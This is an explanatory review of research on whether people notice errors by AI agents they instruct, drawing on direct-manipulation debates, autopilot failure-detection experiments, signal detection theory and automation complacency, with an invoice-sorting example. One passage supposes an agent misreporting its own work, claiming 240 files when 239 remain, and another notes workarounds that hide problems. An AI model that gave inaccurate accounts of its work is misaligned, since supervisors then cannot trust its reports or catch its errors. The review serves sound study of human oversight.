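# How well people notice the errors of AI agents they direct by instruction

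## What direct manipulation, indirect specification and error detection mean

People can control a computer in two broad ways. In direct manipulation, a person acts on the object itself through small, visible, reversible actions, such as dragging a file, and sees the effect of each one immediately. In indirect specification, the person states a goal, a target or an instruction, for example in a written prompt, and an automated system carries it out. If the system plans and takes several actions with software tools, it is an agent, and the person who instructed it becomes its supervisor, responsible for noticing and correcting errors. Researchers in human-computer interaction have debated the two kinds of control since the early 1980s, mostly over speed, ease of learning and users' sense of control. They also discussed error detection early on, though more through claims than measurements.

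Suppose someone has a folder of 240 scanned invoices with names like "scan_0117" and wants to rename each file with its date and supplier and move it to a folder for its year. She could do this by hand in a file manager such as the Macintosh Finder, which the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen treats as the canonical example of direct manipulation. She opens a scan, reads the date, types a name and drags the file onto the folder marked 2024. If she drops it on 2023 by mistake, she sees it land in the wrong folder and drags it back. Around the fiftieth invoice, she finds one dated December but paid in January and has to decide which date to use. The job takes an afternoon, and she can still miss errors. If she reads 03/04 as 3 April when the supplier meant 4 March, the wrong name looks as plausible as the right one.

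With an agent, she types one sentence asking for the same result. A few minutes later, the agent reports that it has finished, and she sees a row of tidy folders. Suppose the agent settled the December question its own way, misread a faint 2021 as 2024, and overwrote one file with another because it gave both the same name. The folders would look just as tidy. She would find the first two errors only by opening files and comparing their contents with their names. She would find the third only by counting the files, because the overwritten one is gone. All three are silent errors, which produce no warning, failed check or visibly broken result. However, she also avoids typing 240 names by hand, any of which she could have mistyped.

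### The principles and the two gulfs

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, coined the term direct manipulation after talking with people who were unusually fond of certain programs. Shneiderman, in *Direct Manipulation* (1983), found these features in the programs they liked:

- The object of interest stays continuously in view.
- The user works by physical actions or labelled buttons, without complex syntax.
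- Operations are rapid, incremental and reversible, and their effect on the object shows immediately.

His later books omit a fourth principle, about letting novices begin with a few commands, as the handbook chapter *Instrumental Interaction* (2024) notes. The chapter also points out that the key publications never define "object of interest". That matters for the invoices because a file manager keeps names and icons in view, while the owner cares about a date printed inside the scan. Johnson and Roberts, in *Direct manipulation*, part of a retrospective on the Xerox Star office computer, similarly observe that file management has one level of indirection built in, because the screen only represents the information.

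Shneiderman claimed that formatting mistakes in a full-page text editor are apparent at once, and that video games need no error messages because players can see and reverse the results of what they do. His favourite comparison was with driving, where the driver turns the wheel, watches the scene change and refines the turn. He asked readers to imagine instead typing a command to turn left by 30 degrees, and then a second command to find out where the car was pointing. His evidence was mostly the enthusiasm of users, together with some experiments on speed and learning. He also warned that a picture can mislead, since users may grasp the analogy quickly and then draw wrong conclusions about what the program permits. His claim that errors are easy to see seems safe to accept for errors that alter the visible picture, but it does not cover the misread 03/04.

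*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) uses mental effort to explain why such interfaces feel direct. It describes two gulfs between a person's goals and the state of a machine. To cross the gulf of execution, the person has to turn an intention into something the machine accepts. The gulf of evaluation is crossed when the person works out from the output whether the machine has reached the goal. In the paper's example, an operator wants to control how fast the water in a tank rises. If the gauge shows only the current level, the operator must watch it for a while and work out the rate mentally. A gauge that shows the rate narrows the gulf of evaluation.

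To notice an error, a user has to bridge the gulf of evaluation, which means working out what the system did and whether it matches what she wanted. A prompt may greatly narrow the gulf of execution, the gap between her goal and the commands the system accepts, because the invoice owner writes roughly what she would say to a colleague. Evaluating the result may still take her a lot of work. Hutchins and colleagues contrasted interfaces that work as a model world, where the user acts on things, with interfaces that work as a conversation, where the user exchanges descriptions of things. The agent's completion message is a description, so she has to look at the files to check it.

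They also saw limits to directness. They wrote that a repetitive operation is probably best done by a script, and that direct manipulation has trouble handling whole classes of objects and makes the user responsible for precision. Renaming 240 files is one such repetitive operation. Directness doesn't help a user who understands the task poorly, either.

Prompts also may not shorten the gulf of execution as much as they appear to. Masson, Malacria and colleagues (2024) argue in *DirectGPT* that prompts bring back the difficulties of the old command line, because they are wordy and convey intent badly, and because describing one shape in a drawing is much harder than pointing at it. They add that a small change of wording can produce an unexpected result, and that a request to edit one part often alters others.

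Nielsen (2023), in *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years*, called this style of control "intent-based outcome specification", in which the user states the desired result and leaves the steps to the computer. He compared it with two older styles. In batch processing, users handed in a complete job and collected the printout the next morning, when the slightest error might have ruined it. In command-based interaction, which for him includes windows and icons, users give one command at a time and can reassess after each, so they do not need a complete goal at the start. Stating an outcome "completely reverses the locus of control", in his words, and users who do not know how the system did something may find it harder to correct.

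Nielsen's later essay, *Intent by Discovery*, extends the argument to agents. He argues that the user becomes a supervisor instead of an operator, and that the hard part of the job becomes verifying the work instead of doing it. He also sees long agent runs as a return to batch processing, because users wait for hours without knowing whether the work is on track. Both essays are expert opinion and don't measure how many errors people caught.

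### The debate of 1997

*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) comes from public debates between the two at two conferences. Pattie Maes ran the software agents group at the MIT Media Laboratory. Unlike present agents, many of hers learned a user's interests by watching and then made suggestions unasked. One took something close to a modern instruction. A seller could tell it to ask $12 for a second-hand CD, go no lower than $9, and wait most of two months before dropping the price.

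Shneiderman's main concern was responsibility. He held that people will take responsibility for what they do with a system if they understand the display, can predict the system and feel in control. His best example of noticing errors was a chart of 4,700 young offenders, plotted by age and by the number of days until a decision on their treatment. The rules allowed 25 days, and anyone looking at the chart could see that more cases than expected had run over. The chart also had some odd lines of points, which his team first took for a bug. Clicking on them brought up a group of young people who had all come in on one day, in one county, on the same narcotics charge. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything a person's eye picks up in a tenth of a second. This is one anecdote, chosen by an advocate of direct manipulation, but it illustrates how a display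 can let people notice things nobody thought to ask about, which is harder with a prompt.

Maes agreed that good displays were valuable but argued that they were no longer enough. The web was vast, unstructured and always changing, most new users had no training, and the number of things to keep track of kept growing, so people would have to delegate to agents as they do to assistants and students. She said she would not repair her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing it. She accepted losing control over details provided the job got done "in a more-or-less satisfactory way". Maes saw agents and direct manipulation as complementary, and thought the main difficulty was designing agents that users could understand and overrule.

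A questioner asked about cockpits and medical systems. Maes answered that she had chosen applications in which an error costs little, such as the suggestion of a dull web page, because she thought it very hard to make agents that always do the right thing. Shneiderman worried that operators who cannot predict an automatic system will switch it off in an emergency, even when it could help them. (Later research gave much attention to the opposite failing, complacency, in which people check automation less because it has been reliable so far.)

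The printed version has a sidebar about Shneiderman's autofocus camera, which Maes had suggested was a sort of agent. Alan Wexelblat was taking pictures with it while they were speaking. He pointed it at the stage, but it focused on the poster behind. Shneiderman discovered this when he went through the slides and found almost all of them unusable. He blamed himself for giving poor instructions, Wexelblat as the user, and the manufacturer for a design without proper feedback.

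By the end of their debate, Shneiderman and Maes nearly agreed on a design in which adaptive processes run out of sight and the user works through a direct manipulation interface. Maes thought they had disagreed partly because he studied professionals with orderly data and she studied casual users of the web. Neither gave figures on how often users catch an agent's mistakes, and Shneiderman ended by urging studies of real users doing real tasks. Maes had limited her case to agents whose mistakes do little harm, but that limit no longer describes the field. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues point out in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* that an agent that shops can spend money in unintended ways or leak a card number, and an agent that runs code can corrupt files.

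### Four sources of error

Shneiderman's division of blame for the photographs suggests sorting errors by where they arise. With an agent there are at least four places:

- Specification. The fault lies in what the person asked for, including any requirement left unstated. The invoice owner never said whether the invoice date or the payment date decides the year.
- Interpretation. The instruction was adequate, and the system took it in another sense. She wrote "invoice date" and the agent used the date on which someone scanned the page.
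- Execution. The system had the right aim and carried it out badly, as when it misread 2021 or wrote one file over another.
- Report. The system's account of its own work is wrong. The closing message gives 240 files, and the folders hold 239.

These types of error can be hard to separate in practice. People can't always tell whether an agent misread an instruction or carried it out badly, and "execution error" in its wider sense covers both, since in both cases the instruction was adequate and the system failed to follow it. Bansal and colleagues describe an agent that has to fix a bug in a program. It may miss the requirement that the fix must work with older versions, change the code but neglect the tests, or remove an unrelated function. Missing the requirement is a specification error if no one had mentioned older versions, and an interpretation error if the request mentioned them and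 the agent overlooked it.

Distinguishing these errors is useful because a check that catches one kind can be useless against another. If the owner looks closely enough, she will find interpretation and execution errors by comparing the folders with the prompt. This comparison will never reveal a specification error, because the result matches the prompt but not what she had in mind. A false report makes her easiest check unreliable. Nielsen proposes that agents should issue a receipt after each task, listing what they changed, what they assumed and what the user can still undo. Such a receipt could alert her to the December question if it is accurate.

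Work done by hand also has errors of specification, but the person doing it tends to discover them when she has to make a decision. The owner who reaches the December invoice has to stop and choose. She also makes slips in carrying out the work, but she has little need for anyone else to interpret her words and report back to her.

### What changes together

Moving from the file manager to the prompt alters several things at once.

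| What changes | Sorting the invoices by hand | Sorting them by prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The owner makes every move | The agent makes every move |
| Size of each step | One name or one drag | Up to 240 files for one instruction |
| Visibility of intermediate states | Each new name and place appears on the screen | The owner may see only the finished folders |
| Ease of undoing | One command reverses one move | Reversal involves many files, and an overwritten file may be gone |
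| Time of checking | During the work, move by move | Usually after the work |

The difference in each row could by itself affect how well people notice errors. People who perform an action know that it happened, and Nielsen says they lose this knowledge when they delegate. A large step has more places where people can miss an error. People cannot become suspicious of an intermediate state they never see. Being able to undo an action affects how useful it is to notice an error more than whether people notice it. For example, someone who finds a mistake in a sent email cannot unsend it. People who check at the end have to reconstruct what they would have seen by checking along the way.

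So if a study gave one group a file manager and another group an agent, and the second group missed more errors, the result would not show which of the five rows was responsible. Even with two settings for each row, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and such a study compares two of them. Some combinations make no sense, since nobody can check each step of a process that stays hidden until the end, but many of the others exist. Early Unix commands, as Nielsen recalls, gave feedback only when something failed, so the user took small steps and saw little of their effect. A script sets out every step in advance and then runs them all in one go. Many agents operate the same windows and buttons that a person would. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) describes a loop in which a model reads the state of the screen and generates a command, and a controller carries it out by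 simulating human input. A supervisor could watch every click. Designers can also add checkpoints, at which the agent waits for approval, or keep a trace, which is a record of the agent's plan and actions to read afterwards.

DirectGPT, built by Masson and colleagues, is an interface on top of ChatGPT that lets users select a word or a shape, confine a prompt to it, reuse earlier prompts as buttons, see changes highlighted, and undo them. Participants editing text, code and drawings were 50% faster, used 50% fewer prompts, and were 25% more successful with DirectGPT than with plain ChatGPT. Both versions used the same underlying chatbot, so the improvement came from the interface. Because the features were tested together, it is unknown which of them helped. Success at editing also doesn't show how well participants would notice a planted error.

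Another obstacle is that working by hand and using an agent produce different errors. By hand, the owner has to catch her own slips, while with an agent she has to catch its misreadings, which may be rarer or better hidden. An experimenter can plant identical faults in both conditions, for instance by making files land in the wrong folder, but that is a natural mistake for an agent and a bizarre result when the owner has dragged the file correctly herself. The time allowed for checking also matters. If the agent saves three hours, a study that lets the owner spend them checking could easily reach the opposite answer from one that does not.

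### Hits, misses and false alarms

Any study of noticing needs a way to measure it, and the usual measures come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use for any task of telling a signal from its absence. Here the signal is an error. A hit is an error the supervisor notices, a miss is an error she doesn't notice, and a false alarm is correct work she judges to be wrong. The hit rate H is the share of faulty items she flags, and the false alarm rate F is the share of correct items she flags. H means little on its own, because a supervisor who flags every item has a hit rate of 100%.

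The theory assumes that each item gives the supervisor some impression of wrongness, stronger on average for faulty items, and that she flags an item when the impression passes her threshold. In the standard version, the impressions from correct and from faulty items form two bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations:

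d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of zero means that she cannot tell faulty work from correct work at all. Response bias is the placing of the threshold, and a common measure of it is

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A positive c means that she is reluctant to call something an error, and a negative c that she is quick to.

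Suppose, with invented numbers, that supervisors judge 100 finished files through each of two interfaces, and that 20 of the files are faulty.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, out of 20 faulty files | 18 | 10 |
| False alarms, out of 80 correct files | 12 | 4 |
| Right judgements, out of 100 | 86 | 86 |
| Hit rate | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| False alarm rate | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 2.32 | 1.64 |
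| Response bias c | −0.12 | 0.82 |

Accuracy is 86% for both interfaces, but users of B missed ten faulty files, while users of A missed only two and raised eight more false alarms. Which interface is preferable depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a needless second look. Accuracy also depends on how common errors are. If only 5 files in 100 were faulty and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, accuracy would be about 85% with A and 93% with B, so B would look better even though its users miss half the errors. A supervisor who approved every file without reading it would be 95% accurate.

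The two measures also help show whether a hit rate rose because users got better at telling errors from correct work or because they lowered their threshold for reporting an error. Suppose a prominent warning makes users of B more suspicious without showing them anything new about the files. Their d′ stays at 1.64, and if c falls to zero, the hit rate rises from 50% to about 79% while false alarms rise from 5% to about 21%. Someone who counted only hits would wrongly conclude that the warning had improved detection. A display that placed each scanned date beside the new file name, however, might raise d′ itself.

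These measures suit a set of finished items better than a process that someone watches as it runs. A stretch of correct work doesn't divide naturally into items, so the false alarm rate has no obvious denominator. The researcher must also decide how soon after an error a reaction still counts as a hit. Time to detection becomes a separate measure, because a hit can come too late to prevent harm. The invoice owner who notices the overwritten file after a month has detected the error but may still have lost the invoice.

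## Detecting failures while steering by hand and while watching an autopilot

Some of the cleanest evidence on whether control helps people notice errors comes from 1970s experiments on pilots and autopilots. Participants either steered a moving mark on a screen or watched an autopilot steer it, and had to notice when the controls started to respond differently. The display and the failure were the same in both cases, and participants always checked while the work was going on. So of the five things that change between sorting invoices by hand and by prompt, the main one that changed here was who acted.

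### The tracking experiment

Wickens and Kessel (1977) tested five student pilots in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection*, a University of Illinois report whose journal version appeared in 1979. Each student used a joystick to keep a cursor on a target that wandered across a screen along a partly predictable path, while a random disturbance also moved the cursor. In the automatic condition, the student watched the same display while a simulated autopilot steered. The autopilot reacted to errors after a short delay, which Wickens and Kessel adjusted for each student until the autopilot tracked about as well as the student did.

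The failure was a sudden change in how the joystick worked. Normally, the position of the stick mostly set the cursor's speed. After the failure, it mostly set the cursor's acceleration, so the cursor kept gathering speed for as long as the stick stayed pushed over. (In the equation for the controls, speed has the weight 1 − a and acceleration the weight a, and a jumped from 0.3 to 0.9.) This made the cursor much harder to steer, because the student had to start slowing it before it reached the target. The computer made the change without warning, and only when the cursor was already close to the target, since at other moments the cursor might have jumped visibly.

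Students pulled a trigger when they noticed the change. A response within six seconds counted as a hit, and if none came, the controls went back to normal. Wickens and Kessel divided the remaining time into six-second intervals to calculate a false alarm rate. Each trial lasted two and a half minutes and contained four or six failures. After two days of practice, each student faced 30 failures in each condition.

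All five students responded faster when they were steering, but they also missed more failures, and the response times cover only the failures they caught. Their hit rates average 48% when steering and 69% when watching, with false alarm rates of about 12% and 14%. Those averages give a d′ of roughly 1.2 for steering and 1.6 for watching. Wickens and Kessel describe detection while steering as "only slightly less accurate", and on their accuracy measure, which combines hits and false alarms, the difference was consistent in only three of the five students.

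Whether it matters more to notice failures quickly or to miss fewer of them depends on the work. A pilot close to the ground may have only a few seconds to react. The owner of the invoices can usually notice a misfiled one a little later without harm, but she must not miss it, so on these figures she would be better off watching.

In some trials, the students also had to balance an unstable second cursor with a finger of the other hand. This is the average share of failures they caught:

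| | Steering by hand | Watching the autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| No second task | 48% | 69% |
| Easy second task | 40% | 64% |
| Hard second task | 35% | 52% |

When Wickens and Kessel considered speed and accuracy together, the second task harmed detection by about the same amount whether the students steered by hand or watched the autopilot. Making the second task harder had little further effect on overall detection, because the students responded slightly faster as they became less accurate. Throughout, they detected failures faster when steering by hand.

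### Practice by hand before watching

Every student in that experiment both steered and watched, so what they learned from steering could also have helped them watch. Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, separated the two tasks with eighteen new participants. *The Internal Model*, their earlier conference paper on what appears to be the same experiment, describes three groups. One steered for three days and then watched for three, another watched first and then steered, and a control group watched for all six days.

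In the second experiment, the people who steered detected failures both faster and more accurately than those who watched. On a score that combined speed and accuracy, the gap between steering and watching was about five times as large as in the first experiment. Scores for watching had hardly changed, so nearly all of the increase came from better detection by hand. Kessel and Wickens suggest that the earlier students, who kept switching between the two conditions, had come to rely on what they saw and neglect what they felt through the stick. That is plausible, but the groups were small, and the participants in the second experiment could also earn extra money by detecting failures well. Steering made detection faster in both experiments, but more accurate only in the second.

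The more useful result is that people who had steered for three days were then better at watching than people who started out by watching. General familiarity with the equipment doesn't seem to explain this, since the control group had just as much practice and did not improve in its second session. Practice at watching gave people only a small advantage when they began to steer, which was not statistically reliable and was gone by the second day.

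When Kessel and Wickens compared the two groups after they had swapped roles, the people now watching still detected failures less well than the people now steering, despite their earlier practice at steering. The training also used the same display and the same kind of failure as the later test. The experiment does not show how long the benefit of steering practice lasts once someone stops steering, or whether it helps with a new kind of failure.

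### Landings, where watching was better

Ephrath and Young (1981), in *Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures*, asked whether a pilot should operate the controls by hand or supervise an automatic controller. Their earlier experiments had given opposite results. In Young's 1969 experiment, as Wickens and Kessel describe it, people watching a simple tracking task took two to five times as long to notice a change in the controls as people doing the tracking. In Ephrath's simulated landings, people noticed failures sooner and missed fewer of them when they were watching than when they were steering.

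Ephrath and Curry reported a fuller landing study in 1977. Gawron (2019) describes its design in *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of research on failure detection for the MITRE Corporation. Fifteen professional pilots landed a simulator with no visibility. They flew the whole approach by hand, or gave the autopilot sideways control, up-and-down control or both. The wind varied, and on some approaches one of the two controls failed. The pilots noticed every failure in a control that the autopilot was working, but they were slower to notice failures in a control they were working by hand, and missed some of them.

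Gawron quotes the engineer William Rouse, who in 1981 proposed a way to reconcile the conflicting findings. He suggested that controlling a system helps people detect failures if it gives them useful cues and their workload leaves them free to use those cues. Otherwise, controlling only distracts them from looking for failures. Gawron finds this a very plausible explanation of why people detected failures better when steering in simple tracking tasks, but better when watching in landings.

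The part about cues fits well. When the joystick suddenly started to set acceleration, the students had to steer differently, so they got information about the failure from their own movements. The failures in Ephrath's earlier landing experiment were gradual deviations from the flight path. Wickens and Kessel point out that a pilot can correct such a drift without changing how he steers, so he gets little information about it from his hands. He may take it for wind.

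How well people notice an autopilot's failure also depends a good deal on what the failure looks like. In a 1968 simulator study that Gawron reviews, pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft, but only 5 of 216 in which it slowly steered the aircraft off course. Without a warning light, they took an average of about 16 seconds to notice the first kind and 7 seconds for the second. When an autopilot stops working, there may be no visible change for a while, especially if the aircraft is already flying straight.

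Workload explains less than Rouse's account suggests. If it were the main reason for the conflict, a second task should have reduced the advantage of steering in the Illinois experiments. In the first of them it did not, although in the later one it did harm steering more than watching. Ephrath and Curry separated the effect of workload from the effect of who was in control, and found that the second of these dominated. Workload was lowest when the pilot only monitored, according to their abstract. (Gawron's review has it the other way round.)

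The kind of extra work may matter more than the amount. Gawron describes another experiment by Wickens and Kessel, published in 1980, in which only mental arithmetic made people worse at detecting failures while watching an autopilot, and only a second tracking task made them worse while steering by hand. Wickens and Kessel's explanation was that detecting failures while watching draws on perception and thought, as arithmetic does, while detecting them while steering relies partly on the resources people use to make movements.

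The difference in cues therefore seems the better explanation, but these studies do not prove it, because the landing and tracking experiments also differed in their participants, displays and number of things to control. A proper test would include both kinds of failure in one landing task and vary the workload.

### Why steering might help

Wickens and Kessel favoured feedback through the hand as the explanation. People can sense the position and movement of their limbs without looking, an ability psychologists call proprioception. After a failure, the students began moving the stick faster to regain control of the cursor, even before they pulled the trigger. Detections while steering by hand built up steeply for a little over a second after the failure and then more slowly, but detections while watching showed no such slowdown.

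Their explanation also accounts for the missed failures. For a second or two, the student can feel that she is steering differently. Then she adapts, and her corrections keep the cursor closer to the target, leaving a smaller error to notice. The autopilot did not adapt, so the cursor strayed further and a person watching had a larger error to notice.

The direct evidence for the role of the hand is weaker than this account might suggest. Faster stick movements went with faster detection, but the partial correlation was only −0.17, and the visible error on the screen predicted response times better. Gawron reports that Kessel and Wickens also compared a joystick that resisted movement with one that moved freely. They expected people to detect failures less well with the free joystick, but detection was no worse. Resistance therefore does not seem to matter, though proprioception still could,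 because people can feel the position and speed of a free joystick.

People may also detect failures better while steering because they can predict how the cursor should move. Someone who pushes the stick knows what she has just asked for and can compare it with what the cursor does. Someone watching sees the cursor move but can't easily tell whether the autopilot or the random disturbance moved it. If the controls seem odd, the person steering can also give the stick a small push and see what happens. Kessel and Wickens list this as an advantage of control, although they did not test it separately.

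Another factor is the person's internal model, her learned expectation of how the system behaves when it is working properly. The more precise this expectation is, the smaller the departure she can notice. Wickens and Kessel at first thought this mattered little in their results, because the same students had done both tasks and could use whatever they had learned in either. The transfer experiment gives it much better support, because people who had stopped steering were still better at watching, even without the feel of the stick or knowledge of their own moves.

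### Feeling in control is a separate measure

Feeling in control does not necessarily help people notice errors. Psychologists call the experience of causing something through one's own action the sense of agency. In their October 2026 preprint, *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle studied it in people who gave an instruction that a computer then carried out. They distinguish an immediate feeling of agency from the judgement people make when asked afterwards. They measured the feeling using intentional binding, an effect in which people perceive the time between their own voluntary action and its result as shorter than it was.

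In the first experiment, with data from 35 people online, participants pressed a key and heard a beep. A synthetic voice then named a direction, and a square moved that way. Participants estimated one of the gaps between these events in milliseconds. They underestimated the gap between key press and beep, overestimated the gap between voice and movement, and showed no clear error on the gap between beep and voice.

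The second experiment, with data from 47 people, removed the beep and added a simple game in which a character moved left or right to win or lose points. In one condition, participants chose the direction with an arrow key. In the other, they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. In both conditions, participants underestimated the gap between the key press and the voice, but not the gap between the voice and the movement. Choosing the direction made no difference to these estimates, but afterwards those who had chosen it mostly judged that they had caused the movement, while those who had pressed the space bar mostly judged that they had not.

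Didion and colleagues conclude that people do not automatically feel agency over the final outcome of an instruction, even when they accept on reflection that they caused it. This conclusion calls for caution because no participant ever moved the character directly, so the study can't show how much of the feeling is lost by giving an instruction. Participants also never estimated the whole time from their key press to the movement. The analysis used the residuals from a regression of the estimates on the length of the gap. Residuals normally average about zero across all the gaps together, so a gap that counts as "shorter than it was" may only have seemed short compared with the others, although the raw estimates reportedly showed a similar pattern.

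The study did not measure error detection. The computer always moved in the direction the participant chose, so there were no errors to detect. How much control people feel they have need not match how well they spot errors. Students in the first Illinois experiment caught fewer failures when they were steering, even though they had more control. Didion and colleagues cite research suggesting that people become most aware of their sense of agency when an action does not turn out as they expected. But in that case noticing the problem changes the feeling, which doesn't show that a stronger feeling would have helped them notice. They recommend designs that make people pause and think about their responsibility for what they ask a computer to do. This might encourage checking, but they have not tested whether it does.

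### What could carry over to work on a screen

Feedback through the hand depends on continuous physical control, which most office work doesn't involve. Dragging an invoice to the 2024 folder feels much the same whether or not 2024 is the right year. A person could feel the mouse start to lag, but that wouldn't help them notice that an invoice was in the wrong folder.

People who direct an agent can still predict its results, but in less detail. When the owner of the invoices drags a file herself, she expects it to appear in a particular folder and notices if it doesn't. She has no such expectation for each file an agent moves, because she didn't decide where it should go. She can still predict features of the whole result, such as the number of files, and she can test the agent on five invoices whose correct names she already knows.

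The internal model seems the most likely to carry over. Someone who has renamed fifty invoices by hand knows which supplier's scans are faint and that some invoices from December were paid in January, so she has a better idea of where an agent might go wrong. One experiment in Gawron's review is closer to this kind of work than the joystick studies are. Thirty maritime students dealt with disturbances in a ship's systems, using a support system that either required them to enter values themselves or made the diagnosis automatically. Both versions gave the same advice, but students with the automatic one took more incorrect actions. When the experimenters removed the support, students who had entered the values themselves approached the problems in a more structured way. The experiment measured how well students dealt with faults, which is related to noticing them but is a different skill.

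Corrections can hide a failure, and this may matter for agents too. The Illinois autopilot did not compensate for the failure, so the error stayed visible. In Young's experiment, people watched a display while another person controlled it and adapted to the change, which may be part of why the watchers took so long to notice it. An agent that works around an obstacle may likewise leave its supervisor little sign of the problem, even if the workaround was bad.

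All of these experiments used faults in how a system responded to control. None tested whether people notice that they have asked for the wrong thing, and steering by hand may give no advantage in noticing that kind of error. The Illinois students also knew that failures were coming and encountered one about every 30 seconds, which made it much easier to stay alert than with a system that hardly ever fails.

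## Why people miss failures in automation that usually works

People who see a failure every 30 seconds have good reason to keep looking for the next one. Most automation worth installing fails far less often, and its supervisors can go for days without finding anything. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which draws mainly on process plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers automate a task because they think a machine will do it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the machine does it properly. They also leave the operator the parts they could not automate, which tend to be the hard ones.

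Bainbridge added that people cannot pay attention for much more than half an hour to a display on which very little happens, a finding from wartime and later research on vigilance. She also argued that an operator who seldom controls the process gradually loses the skill to take over and the sense of how the process normally behaves. Her paper included no experiment, but later researchers tested several parts of its argument.

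### The reliability experiments

Much of this testing used the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a NASA computer program that simulates the mix of jobs in a cockpit. The participant uses a joystick to keep a drifting marker near the centre of a window. She also switches pumps on and off to hold fuel tanks at their target levels. Another panel has gauges whose pointers hover around the middle, and when one strays too far, she must press a key to correct the malfunction. Experimenters can automate any of these jobs and leave her the others.

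Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a simulation of this kind over four half-hour sessions. Participants did the tracking and fuel management by hand while an automated routine monitored the gauges. The routine caught only some of the malfunctions, and participants were responsible for noticing the ones it missed. The percentage it caught, called its reliability, stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level. For the others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

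After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. When watching the gauges was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. This suggests that the failures were easy enough to see, and that people who missed them were presumably attending to their other tasks, the marker and the fuel.

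People missed more failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it changed. The constant group included people whose automation was always poor, so the result does not show that reliable automation makes people careless, though it is often read that way. Changes in reliability may remind people to reconsider how closely to watch the automation, a reminder they don't get from an agent that makes the same kind of mistake at the same rate every week.

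The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. It attributes complacency largely to attention, which is consistent with the single-task result. Returning the automated task to the person now and then is a more promising remedy. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found that people monitored automation better when tasks were reallocated in this way, whether the changes were based on a model or on the person's own performance. This fits the Illinois finding that people watched an autopilot better after they had spent some days steering.

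In these experiments the automation still failed repeatedly. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, had it fail only once per session, which is closer to ordinary work. Most participants noticed the failure when monitoring was their only task. When they also had to do the other tasks, only about half noticed it, and fewer did when it came late in the session than when it came early. Each participant can only catch or miss one failure, so a study like this needs many participants and is a poor measure of any individual's ability.

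### When checking less is sensible

Supervisors have other things to do with their time, and simple arithmetic shows why they might reasonably check less as failures become rarer. Suppose the owner of the 240 invoices needs half a minute to compare a file with its new name, and that every wrong name she overlooks will cost her 20 minutes of searching later. If p is the chance that a file is wrong, checking it saves her 20p minutes on average. The check is worth its half minute only if

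20p > 0.5, or p > 2.5%.

Suppose also that 40 of the scans are faint and agents get faint scans wrong four times as often as clear ones. The table compares three agents of increasing reliability, assuming that she checks only the files worth checking and that checking a file always reveals any error in it.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate on 40 faint scans | 12% | 4% | 1.2% |
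| Error rate on 200 clear scans | 3% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Files worth checking | 240 | 40 | 0 |
| Errors expected | 10.8 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| Errors she catches | 10.8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Errors she misses | 0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Minutes lost to checking and later searching | 120 | 60 | 22 |

Her hit rate falls from 100% to 44% and then to zero, even though she makes the sensible choice each time. Agent C is ten times as reliable as Agent A, yet it leaves more errors in her folders because she no longer looks for them. She is still better off with Agent C. Checking all of its work would take two hours and save her about 22 minutes.

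The conclusion depends heavily on how much time an error wastes. If one misfiled invoice could waste eight hours of the supervisor's time, the break-even error rate would drop to about 0.1%, and she should check every file from all three agents. A supervisor who keeps the habits she formed when errors were minor will check too little in a job where they are serious.

She also has to know the error rate, and she learns it mainly from the errors she notices, so silent errors make the agent look better than it is. Once she stops checking, she can't find out that the agent is getting a new supplier's invoices wrong. A small random check can reveal that an agent has become much worse, but it is nearly useless for finding one rare mistake. If the agent starts getting 20% of files wrong, ten files picked at random have an 89% chance of including at least one error. If it gets 0.5% wrong, the chance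 is only about 5%.

Rarity also affects how she judges the files she does open. In signal detection theory, the best threshold for calling something an error depends on how common errors are. If a fifth of the files are wrong, the odds that a given file is correct are 4 to 1, but if one in a hundred is wrong, they are 99 to 1. Assuming that misses and false alarms are equally harmful, she should then need much stronger evidence before calling an odd-looking date an error. With this stricter threshold, she misses a larger share of the errors, even if her eyesight and her knowledge of the invoices are unchanged.

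It would therefore be unfair to call every miss complacency, because the word implies that someone checked less than the stakes justified, and a count of misses cannot establish that. Still, the arithmetic only partly explains the experiments. It explains why people would closely watch automation that is consistently poor, but not why they would be more likely to miss a failure late in a session than early. Fatigue and wandering attention probably contributed.

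### Losing track of the task

A supervisor who notices a failure may still have trouble dealing with it. People who have handed over a task lose track of its state and find it hard to take over again, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris studied it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that gives advice using stored rules. Their control ranged from making every decision themselves to leaving the decisions to the program. Then the program failed, and they had to carry on without it.

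People who had worked under full automation took longer to make decisions after the failure. They also had poorer situation awareness (knowing what is happening in a task, understanding it and anticipating what comes next). People who had kept more control lost less of this awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had shifted from actively working through each problem to passively receiving an answer.

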